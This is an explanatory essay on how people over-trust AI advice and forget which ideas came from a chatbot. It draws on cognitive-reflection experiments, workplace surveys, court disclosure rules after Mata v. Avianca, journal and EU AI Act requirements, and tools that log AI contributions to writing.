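Shaw and Nave's description sometimes sounds like source confusion, because they suggest that people may come to believe that an AI's reasoning is their own. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a person who adopts an AI's decision as their own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". But a person can adopt an answer as her own either by submitting it under her name while knowing that an AI supplied it, or by believing that she worked it out herself. Shaw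 and Nave measured whether people gave the AI's answer, and did not test whether they believed they had produced it.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting but wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

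Participants with AI access had ChatGPT next to each problem and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give a short explanation along with either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem. Participants then typed their own answer.

This table shows the results of the first experiment, in which 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot.

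| Condition | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the correct answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants with access to the chat opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They had read each answer only moments before, so forgetting where it came from can hardly explain why they followed it.

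The 79.8 per cent overstates the harm from over-trust, because people often make the same mistakes unaided. Those without a chatbot got about 54 per cent of the problems wrong. If the problems on which people opened the chat were otherwise typical, the published figures imply that they solved about 19 per cent of them when the chatbot was wrong, about 27 points below the 46 per cent solved without it. Some people may also have checked the wrong answer and found its explanation convincing, rather than accepting it unchecked.

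Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose. An author's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether she has accepted a bad suggestion, even when she knows it came from an AI.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants without rewards or feedback. Because the rewards and feedback came together, it is unclear which helped. People may have learned from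 the feedback that this chatbot made mistakes, which the analyst would not learn just by caring more about her paper.

People who reject bad advice do not always reach the right answer. Across the three experiments, when people opened the chat and its advice was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it and solved the problem in 19.7 per cent of cases, and rejected it but still gave a wrong answer in 7.1 per cent.

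### Rewards without feedback

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of financial incentives without feedback. They asked participants questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that almost always answered these questions incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

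In one of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The table shows how they answered.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

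Money made people with AI access somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people without AI and rarely admitted that they didn't know. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as suggestions do in many writing tools, and people again almost never declined to answer.

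This could affect a document before there is anything to misremember. With a chatbot, the analyst might give a figure for how many owners would pay the tax, when she might otherwise have written that the city has no good estimate. Her review would then have to catch an error she had already let into the paper by over-trusting the chatbot.

### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave stress that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that is better at a task can be the best choice. Their results illustrate this. Participants with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent of the problems when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so they averaged about 51 per cent overall, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone. If people had used a less accurate chatbot in the same way, access would still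 have helped as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the problems.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. Delegation did not help in their experiments, but a participant who had found chatbots reliable on other subjects had no easy way to know that this one failed on film details. Her decision to trust it might still have been reasonable.

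Oversight requires a reviewer to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong. If she follows the AI in four out of five of those cases, she will miss most of them, even if following it usually improves her work.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 examples of this use and said whether they had thought critically in each. They also rated how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the result.

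Respondents reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the examples. The odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. They were about 30 per cent higher for each extra point of self-confidence and about 36 per cent higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output. General trust in generative AI had no clear relationship with critical thinking after accounting for these task-specific ratings.

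Self-confidence in this survey meant believing that one could do the task without AI, and a person can believe this while knowing that the AI wrote every word. The result on self-confidence therefore doesn't show that people are stricter with text they think is theirs. If the analyst mistakes the tax for her own idea, she may feel more confident about housing policy without knowing any more about the register. Lee and colleagues caution that people's confidence may not match their expertise.

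The survey could not detect self-misattribution because it asked people for examples of using AI, and nobody could offer an example in which they had forgotten the AI was involved. It does show that people review AI output poorly for many reasons that don't involve false memory. When explaining what kept them from thinking critically, 83 respondents mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they did not know the subject.

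Some of these reasons are not over-trust either. An analyst with ten minutes to review a paper may miss the gap in the register whether she thinks the tax was her idea, a chatbot's or a colleague's. The survey also relied on people's own accounts, and Lee and colleagues note that some respondents confused using less effort with thinking less critically. Its correlations do not show that confidence caused the difference in checking.

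### A formula for the two accounts

The earlier sum for source confusion used the chance of catching an error. Shaw and Nave measured how often people followed wrong answers, so it is easier to compare the two accounts by counting missed errors instead. The formula needs three quantities:

- *p* is the share of AI-supplied items that authors take for their own at the time of review. (The earlier sum called this *m*.)
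- m_self is the rate at which they miss errors in those items.
- m_AI is the rate at which they miss errors in items they recognise as the AI's.

The overall rate of missed errors is then

(1 − *p*) × m_AI + *p* × m_self = m_AI + *p* × (m_self − m_AI).

On the right-hand side, m_AI is the rate authors would have with perfect memory, including any effect of over-trust. The other term, *p* × (m_self − m_AI), is the change due to source confusion.

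For an illustration, let *p* be 0.30, the average chance of claiming an AI idea in the processing tree fitted by Zindulka and colleagues. Let m_AI be 0.80, close to the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers. If authors miss 90 per cent of the errors in items they take for their own, source confusion changes the rate by

0.30 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.03,

which is three more missed errors in every hundred. If they miss only 70 per cent, the result is −0.03, or three fewer.

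In both cases, remembering sources makes little difference to the total number of missed errors. Authors would miss 80 of every 100 errors if they remembered every source, and 83 or 77 if they did not. If a reviewer who did not over-trust the AI would miss 50, then over-trust would account for 30 extra missed errors, ten times the effect of source confusion in either direction.

As in the earlier calculation, the harm that forgetting can add is limited, with these values to at most six missed errors in every hundred. Source confusion could prevent up to 24 missed errors in every hundred, but only if authors caught every error in the items they claim as their own, which is unrealistic.

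### Why forgetting could help one author and harm another

Source confusion should do the most harm to people who distrust AI, because forgetting that an idea came from AI removes their reason for being careful. This table gives invented values for two authors who are equally strict with ideas they think are theirs.

| Author | m_AI | m_self | Effect of source confusion when *p* is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
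| Distrusts AI | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6 more missed errors per hundred |
| Trusts AI | 0.90 | 0.60 | 9 fewer missed errors per hundred |

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so m_AI probably varies in this way. They did not measure m_self. If m_self varies less than m_AI, a study could find almost no average effect of source confusion even though the confusion harmed sceptical authors and helped trusting ones.

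Evidence on how people check their own work does not show whether the average effect is positive or negative. People correct less bias in decisions they think are their own, but an author might check an idea more closely if she expects to defend it in public.

### Minutes after writing or a week later

The worked example combines measurements taken at very different times. Zindulka and colleagues tested memory about a week after people had worked with the chatbot, while Shaw and Nave's participants answered within the same session. Many writers review a text within minutes of receiving the AI's suggestions, when they probably remember where most of it came from. If *p* were 0.03 at that point, a ten-point difference between m_self and m_AI would change the result by only 0.3 missed errors per hundred.

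Source confusion is more likely to affect later reviews, such as the analyst's check a month after her chat. But m_AI may also have changed by then. She might be more critical once she has forgotten the chatbot's persuasive explanation, or she might be so used to the tax that she no longer questions it.

Over-trust could also make source confusion more common. A writer who accepts a suggestion with little thought may notice neither its source nor its weaknesses. A week later, she might claim the idea as her own and miss an error in it because she never examined it. This could happen even if believing the idea was hers had no effect on her review. Memory experiments in which people claimed more ideas after improving them show that inattention is not the only cause of false claims. But it could be enough to distort the results of a study that only compared ideas people remembered correctly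 with ideas they misattributed. Researchers therefore need to influence people's beliefs about the source, as well as record those beliefs.

### An experiment to separate the two

Shaw and Nave planted errors but did not test source memory, while Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory but did not plant errors. A decisive experiment would do both and vary the true source and the believed source independently, much as Harvey and Harries did with human forecasts.

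In a first session, participants could develop short policy proposals with a chatbot that supplied half of the ideas, and write up all the ideas themselves. A log would record whether each idea came from the participant or the chatbot. The researchers would then plant the same kinds of errors in proposals from both sources and give participants reference documents for checking the facts. Everyone should review newly worded summaries of the proposals, because if the researchers altered participants' own sentences, some people might notice an error only because they did not remember writing it.

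Each summary would carry a label, chosen at random, that attributed the idea to the participant or the chatbot. This would produce four combinations.

| Who had the idea | Label names the participant | Label names the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | True | False |
| Chatbot | False | True |

If participants believed the labels, the difference between the results under the two labels for the chatbot's ideas would be m_self − m_AI. Using the same labels on participants' own ideas would show whether they had the same effect when people really had done the thinking. Labelling some ideas as another participant's would help to identify over-trust in AI. People who missed more errors in ideas labelled as the chatbot's than in ideas labelled as another participant's would be giving the AI too much credit. Similar results under every label would suggest other causes, such as lack of time or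 knowledge.

Half of the participants would do the review at once and the other half a week later. Immediately after writing, many people would see through a false label, so the researchers would need to measure how much the labels changed beliefs. Suppose that labelling the chatbot's ideas as the participant's own raised the share that people believed were theirs by 40 percentage points, and raised missed errors by 4 points. The estimated effect of the belief, in the cases where the label changed it, would be

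0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10,

or ten more missed errors in every hundred. This calculation assumes that the label affected checking only by changing what people believed about the source.

Reviewing the summaries could distort reviewers' later answers about the source, because someone who found an error might attribute the idea to the chatbot just because it was wrong. The researchers could instead ask a separate, randomly chosen group who saw the same labels but did not review the summaries.

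Using false labels would show the effect of a mistaken belief about who had an idea, but not how much ordinary forgetting matters. To measure the effect of forgetting, the researchers could remove the labels for another set of participants, give half of them an accurate record of who had each idea, and have the others rely on memory. These invented results show the percentage of errors that people might miss in the chatbot's ideas.

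| Time of review | With the record | Without the record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 78% | 80% | 2 points |
| A week later | 78% | 83% | 5 points |

Almost everyone would still remember the sources right away, so the first difference would mostly come from people being more careful when they see a record. If the record had the same effect a week later, the remaining three points would come from source confusion and would directly estimate *p* × (m_self − m_AI).

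Detecting the three-point change would take a very large sample. By the usual formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require participants to review more than 5,000 ideas containing errors in each of the four groups. Detecting a ten-point difference between labels that everyone believed, such as 80 versus 90 per cent of errors missed, would take only about 200 such ideas per label. Having each participant review 20 ideas would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of 20, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Researchers with a limited budget could start with the label comparison to find out whether people check an idea better or worse when they believe it is their own.

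## Oversight that relies on the author

An experiment with planted errors could show whether authors miss more errors after forgetting where an idea came from. How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on premise 3, that some human oversight relies on the author's own check. Courts, publishers, lawmakers and employers already have such arrangements. Some require authors to remember what the AI supplied, so source confusion weakens them even if everyone checks carefully. Others require only a careful check, so source confusion weakens them only if authors are more lenient with ideas they think are their own.

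### *Mata v. Avianca* and the first court orders

American courts began to regulate lawyers' use of AI after a personal injury case. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the time limit and wrote a reply citing several cases that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply and filed it in March 2023. When the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the cases, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. In June the judge jointly fined both men and their firm $5,000.

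Schwartz knew that the cases came from ChatGPT and had even asked it whether one of them was real, so his mistake was trusting AI too much. LoDuca took no part in the research, read the reply for flow and grammar, and trusted his colleague for the rest. Neither lawyer had forgotten a source, and looking up the citations would have exposed the problem regardless of what either man remembered.

Judges responded with orders that covered both checking and disclosure. In June 2023 Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, required lawyers to disclose any generative AI tool they had used and how they had used it. He also presumed that a lawyer who signed a filing had read every authority it cited, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reports that federal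 trial judges had issued 23 orders on AI by February 2024, and that most required filers to disclose which content the AI had produced. Fuentes later withdrew his order, which he had come to see as unnecessary and slightly burdensome (Law360, *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*).

### What lawyers now have to remember

US courts still have no common rule on AI use in filings, and small differences in wording change how much a lawyer has to remember. In January 2026 Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit began requiring anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose it. They must also certify that they have independently verified every factual assertion, legal authority and citation (Esquire Solutions, *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*). To comply, a lawyer needs to remember only that she used AI at some point, because she must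 then check the whole document.

Other rules require a lawyer to know which parts came from the AI. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page, and the judge can then order the filer to identify the specific parts (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2026). Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires lawyers to certify that they have reviewed the portions an AI drafted (Ropes & Gray, *New York*). Connecticut's state judges require independent verification of the citations, authorities and evidence that AI tools produce, and threaten to end the cases of anyone who doesn't comply (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). A lawyer who got a precedent from a chatbot but wrote the paragraph about it herself might later remember finding the precedent herself, and could then in good faith leave it out of a check that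 covers only the AI's output.

A rule can also work without relying on source memory. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* describes a Florida rule that treats a lawyer's signature on a pleading as a statement that she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced. New York's courts took a similar approach in an October 2026 guide. According to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), lawyers there need not disclose AI use, but they must verify every citation and document that they did.

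Rules of this kind work well for citations but less well for arguments. A search for a case gives the same result whoever suggested it. But a lawyer can confirm that a precedent exists and still accept a chatbot's weak reading of it, and she can't find that weakness by searching a database.

Some courts are still adopting disclosure rules, while others have moved to verification. Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, adopted a disclosure rule in October 2026 after a controversy over AI-drafted motions in a murder case (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers*, 2026). In November, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit began requiring human review of every filing that uses AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) calls the move unprecedented. Even a lawyer who remembers exactly how they used AI may be unsure what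 to disclose, because many court orders do not distinguish generative AI from AI in general (UNC Law Library, *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, 2026).

### What researchers declare

The scientific publisher Elsevier updated its rules in June 2026. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) allows authors to use AI to summarise literature, identify research gaps, generate ideas and improve their language. They must add a declaration that names the tool, explains why they used it and confirms that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. They don't have to declare basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but they must declare substantive changes to sentence structure or the organisation of the text.

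An author can complete this declaration accurately without knowing which ideas came from the AI. She may truthfully write that she used it "to suggest hypotheses and improve readability" even if she no longer remembers which hypotheses it suggested. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that readers should be able to understand where AI played a meaningful role. A tool's name and a general purpose do little to help them decide which claims to examine.

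Elsevier also holds authors responsible for ensuring that a manuscript reflects their own analysis, insights and ideas. To ensure this, an author would need to know which ideas are hers. If she spent a month developing a chatbot's hypothesis, she may believe that she thought of it. The analysis could still be entirely her own work.

The long interval between research and publication makes even a general declaration unreliable. A researcher who discussed ideas with a chatbot in March and submits her paper in November may remember only the language editing she did the week before. Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals may also require disclosure for manuscripts drafted before the rules existed, when authors had less reason to keep notes. Elsevier now advises authors to keep a separate record of their AI use, which would spare them from relying on memory.

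### Honest declarations that are wrong

Suppose an editor or a judge asks an author to list the ideas in her text that came from AI. The text contains ten of the chatbot's ideas in her words and ten of her own ideas in the chatbot's words. If she remembered sources as well as the participants in the AI Memory Gap experiment did, she would list about four of the chatbot's ideas and mistakenly include three or four of her own.

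Her list would have seven or eight entries, close enough to the correct ten that its length would not look suspicious. But only about half would be the chatbot's ideas. A reader who used the list to decide what to check would miss most of the chatbot's ideas and spend half the effort on the author's.

Such a list is an honest mistake, unlike a declaration from someone who remembers using AI and chooses not to mention it. Penalties may deter concealment, but they cannot help an author remember what AI contributed. Disclosure orders in two Florida circuits allow sanctions ranging from striking a filing to contempt proceedings, according to the Jax Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*. An author who fears such penalties might start keeping records, or she might declare that AI contributed to everything, which would protect her but not help readers decide which parts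 to check.

### Human review under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human review can replace disclosure. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, according to the wording in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The article applies from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

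In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling, approving the text after a cursory look, or having another AI review it is not enough. A public safety warning qualifies for the exemption if a public official approves it before it goes out and the relevant agency takes responsibility for it.

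This standard is demanding and comes close to what critical review means here. But the definition doesn't require a reviewer other than the person who prompted the AI. The Commission's examples include editors and peer reviewers, so it may expect a second person in many cases. Even so, a knowledgeable author could presumably generate an article, check it herself and publish it without a label if her employer accepted editorial responsibility. Readers would then have no warning that AI was involved, and her check might be the only one.

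Source confusion would not stop an editor from checking the facts in the whole article, but it could cause trouble if the text changed after the review. Under the guidelines, the exemption from labelling lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after editorial sign-off. Suppose the editor approves an article on Monday and the writer has an AI rework two paragraphs on Tuesday. If by Friday the writer believes she reworked them herself, the article may appear with neither a label nor a valid review.

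Article 50(4) also concerns text rather than ideas. The analyst wrote every sentence about the rising tax herself, so her paper would probably fall outside the rule even if an EU city published it. People are worst at remembering that an idea came from an AI when they have written it up in their own words, and the rule is least likely to cover work done this way.

Article 14 sets separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Under an EU amending regulation of July 2026, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

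Awareness of automation bias may help an overseer question what she recognises as the AI's output, but it cannot help her with an AI's judgment that she mistakes for her own. She is unlikely to make this mistake while the AI's score or recommendation is on her screen. It becomes more likely if she writes her own assessment based on the recommendation and then has to reconsider the case months later, when the applicant complains.

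In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object more broadly that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can explain the danger in a manual, but an employer decides how many applications the overseer must review in an hour.

### When the person who prompted the AI approves the result

Much workplace writing and programming falls outside these rules, and the person who prompted the AI may also approve the result. In software, that person could have more code than they have time to check, for example if an AI system writes nine-tenths of a company's code and each engineer contributes 45 times as much code per day as before.

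An engineer who used to spend ten minutes a day rereading her code would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much with the same care. That would fill her working day, so the company would have to rely heavily on automated tests, other reviewers or both.

Source confusion about individual lines should be rare under these conditions, because an engineer who remembers nothing about a line and guesses that the AI wrote it will usually be right. Design decisions may be harder to attribute. An engineer still describes what she wants and chooses between approaches, so she could later remember the AI's approach as her own plan. As with writing, it is still unknown whether that would make her miss a flaw in it.

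A software team can prevent developers from approving code they asked an AI agent to write. When GitHub launched a coding agent in 2025, it applied this rule to projects that require an approving review. The rule does not depend on what the developer remembers, though it still relies on a colleague to read the code before approving it.

There is some evidence that programmers judge AI-assisted code too favourably. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI model, and current models write far better code, so the result is more relevant to people's confidence than to the quality of today's AI-assisted code. The participants also knew they were using the assistant,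 so this is another case of over-trust or overconfidence rather than forgetting.

### Learning from failures and tracing errors

An author who works with a chatbot for months can learn how far to trust it, but only if she remembers which failures were the chatbot's. The error rates from the AI Memory Gap experiment suggest how wrong her judgement could be. Suppose that 10 per cent of the chatbot's ideas have a serious flaw, compared with 2 per cent of her own. She has written up 100 of the chatbot's ideas in her own words, and the chatbot has written up 100 of hers. The table shows what she would conclude from memory.

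| | Ideas | Flawed ideas | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually the chatbot's | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Actually hers | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Credited to the chatbot from memory | 74 | 4.5 | 6.1% |
| Credited to herself from memory | 126 | 7.5 | 5.9% |

The chatbot's ideas are five times as likely to be flawed, but the two sources would seem about equally reliable to her, so she would have no reason to check the chatbot's ideas more carefully than her own. Zindulka and colleagues also mention that people may think less of their own expertise after finding an AI's mistake and remembering it as their own.

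The calculation assumes that discovering a flaw does not change what she remembers. She might instead blame the chatbot for anything that goes wrong and come to distrust it too much. An author who supplied both the ideas and the wording herself, or left both to the chatbot, would learn more from experience, because people remember the source better in those cases.

Tracing an error afterward also depends on source memory. Suppose an owner avoids the higher tax rates by transferring a house to a cousin, and the city investigates how the tax came to allow this. The analyst says, and believes, that she developed the tax after looking at the worst cases. The city might then review how she designs policies. If she had remembered the chat, the city could also have asked whether analysts in other departments had taken similar proposals from the same chatbot.

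The lawyers in *Mata* could eventually explain where the false cases came from because Schwartz remembered using ChatGPT and still had parts of the conversation. A lawyer who sincerely but wrongly remembered finding the cases in a law library would have sent the court looking in the wrong place. Without a record of the chat, the court might never have learned that other lawyers using the same tool were at risk.

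### Whether responsibility makes authors more careful

Most of these arrangements make a person responsible for the finished work, and their defenders can argue that this responsibility is what matters. An author who must answer for every claim has a reason to check every claim, whoever thought of it. Believing that an idea is hers might make her more careful, because she cannot blame a chatbot if the idea is wrong.

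Research on accountability supports part of this argument. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report and followed its wrong directions less often. Because participants knew which information came from the aid, the experiment shows that accountability can reduce over-trust, but not how it affects people who have mistaken an AI's idea for their own.

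The benefit also depends on when people become accountable and to whom. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of earlier research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) conclude that people think more self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if their audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, and if they do not know its views. When people know an audience's views, they tend to shift their own towards them. When they have already committed to a position, having to justify it can lead them to defend it instead of questioning it.

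A lawyer's situation meets several of these conditions. She knows from the start that a judge and an opposing lawyer will read what she files, and that either may look up her citations. LoDuca knew this too but signed without checking the cases. The Tenth Circuit adopted its rule more than three years after *Mata*, which suggests that courts do not consider the threat of sanctions sufficient. Sanctions may still have prevented many false citations.

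The analyst's situation is less favourable. If the council has already said it wants a tax on empty homes, she knows what her audience hopes to read. By the time she rereads the paper, she has also supported the tax for a month, and expecting questions may lead her to prepare a defence. She might find the tax harder to abandon if she believes she invented it than if she remembers that the chatbot suggested it. No study appears to have tested this.

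Accountability could still help her find the gap in the register, because she already knows how the register works. If she expected a well-informed councillor to ask how owners might avoid the tax, she might ask herself the same question before signing. Accountability would help her less in declaring what the AI had supplied. When Stark and colleagues offered people money to avoid unconscious plagiarism, most participants still made errors. An author under threat of sanctions could likewise try hard to list the AI's ideas and still get the list wrong.

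## Records, interfaces and second readers

Threats and rewards may not help authors remember where their ideas came from, so researchers have looked for other remedies. Some remedies replace memory with a record, some try to make the source more memorable during writing, and others change who checks the text or when. The researchers who built the tools described here studied how people wrote with them and felt about them, but not whether the tools reduced source confusion or helped anyone catch an error.

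### Logs of prompts and pasted text

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a text editor that keeps every prompt and AI reply beside the document. When a writer pastes in part of a reply, the editor colours it orange and links it to the prompt, and a chart shows how much of the text is the AI's. Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on one story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in an ordinary editor with a chat panel.

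| Average per writer | Ordinary editor | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking for new content | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| Share of the story in the AI's exact words | 13.66% | 3.48% |
| Comfort with publishing under their own name (out of 7) | 3.39 | 4.92 |
| Help in telling others about AI use (out of 7) | 3.14 | 6.31 |

The difference in comfort is uncertain because there were so few writers, but the fall in AI wording fits what they said in interviews. One writer watched the coloured text and said it "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

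That reaction could make source confusion worse. When a writer rewrites a pasted passage, HaLLMark removes the colour and counts the new words as hers. The colour no longer reminds her that the idea came from the AI, and people in the AI Memory Gap experiment remembered the source worst when they had put an AI idea in their own words. The writers asked for new content about as often with HaLLMark as without it, so the fall in AI wording does not show that they took fewer ideas from the AI.

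Writers could label such passages "AI-influenced" by hand, and did so for about 3 per cent of their text. Labelling works only if they notice the influence, which is easiest straight after the rewriting. The prompts and replies also stay in the history, so a writer who has forgotten a source can look for it there.

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a newer tool that works with AI agents that edit documents directly. The writer types a request into the document next to the passage it concerns, and the software stores the request with the text before and after the change. Anyone with access to the history can later select a phrase and see which request produced it.

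Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for more than four months. One of them was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, and traced it to an instruction to the AI that was so vague that the agent had also changed another file. Xiao collected these accounts in informal conversations and did not compare Reactant with other ways of working. Still, the case shows how a record can help a reader who did not write the prompt. Reactant's history does not show the source of changes made outside it, so a sentence the author typed looks the same as one she pasted from another chatbot.

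### Why records capture wording better than ideas

Software can detect pasted text, but a writer can also take an idea and reword it completely. A log of the analyst's document would show only her typing. To find the source of the tax, someone would have to compare her paper with the chat. General standards for recording how a document was made offer little help because, as *LLMography* (2026) points out, they do not specify how to represent prompts, accepted suggestions or rejected alternatives.

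Several research teams have tried to trace where ideas came from. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, which uses a language model to break the goals of a chat into specific requirements and estimate who introduced or prompted each one. In 638 real conversations, AI models contributed between 11 and 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and contributed more to the details than to the overall direction.

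When ten people saw CoTrace's analysis of their chats, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that people had misjudged the AI's part in their work. Some of the shift could also come from people deferring to the analysis, which is an AI's judgment.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simpler comparison for AI-written peer reviews based on a human's review. A language model labels the idea in each sentence "human" if it follows entirely from the human's review, "hybrid" if it follows partly, and "AI" if it does not follow at all. The method needs a copy of what the person wrote before the AI was involved. The analyst could create one by saving a dated list of her own ideas before she opens a chatbot.

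*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of the same name that needs no record of the writing process. The detector reduces a document to an outline that leaves out most of the wording, then uses a trained model to classify the ideas in the outline as a person's or an AI's. To test it, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68 per cent of the stories as having AI ideas, while a leading detector based on wording flagged 8 per cent.

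IdeaLens missed nearly a third of these stories even though an AI had supplied the whole outline, so a single AI proposal among an author's own ideas would presumably be harder to detect. IdeaLens checks whether ideas resemble those in AI-written documents, but a person can think of such an idea unaided. A positive result could give an editor a reason to ask questions, but a chat log is much better evidence of where the tax came from.

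### Privacy and surveillance

A record detailed enough to replace memory can also reveal how someone works. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform of the same name that logs typing, pasting, AI use and every time the writer leaves the window. The platform can then issue a certificate with a replay of the session.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. Those who read the certificates rated fairness and trust in the evidence 4.36 out of 5 on average. Writers answered different questions, including one about anxiety, and their average was 3.73. Some writers were uneasy about such detailed recording. The researchers warn that recording could become routine surveillance and that institutions might use certificates as a shortcut to punishment.

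Hoque and colleagues raise a similar concern that publishers and others might use HaLLMark to police writers. One of their participants feared that readers would nitpick a fully transparent text, and another did not want readers to reduce a story to the percentage its author had written. A chat log can reveal even more, because it may contain confidential facts or half-formed opinions that the author decided not to publish.

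How much control an author should have over a record depends on the record's purpose. HaLLMark lets writers edit their history, which suits a private memory aid but makes the history poor evidence against someone who wants to hide AI use. Humanly signs its certificates so that readers can detect later changes. But it doesn't record what a writer does with a chatbot on her phone, and she can retype the answer by hand. If monitoring drives writers to do this, the official record will omit the ideas that most need recording. A private log that the analyst consults before signing might therefore improve oversight more than one her employer inspects.

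### Making the source easier to remember

Zindulka and colleagues suggest several ways to make AI contributions more distinctive in memory. A tool could use different colours, animations or controls for the AI's text and the writer's own. It could also show AI ideas in a separate view and offer editing help within the document. Writers could note in their drafts where the ideas came from, as well as which sentences the AI wrote. The researchers base this advice on source monitoring theory and on how accurately their participants remembered sources, but they did not test any of these changes.

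Visible marks may fail if people don't notice them. More than half of the readers in an experiment on labelled AI text later said no source had been given. A mark that requires a response, such as choosing "AI idea" or "my idea" before accepting a suggestion, might be more memorable, though it would interrupt the writing.

Zindulka and colleagues also recommend consistent workflows, in which a writer handles both the idea and the wording alone or uses AI for both. When that is impractical, they suggest keeping the AI in a stable role. For example, a chatbot asked to proofread should not also propose changes to the argument.

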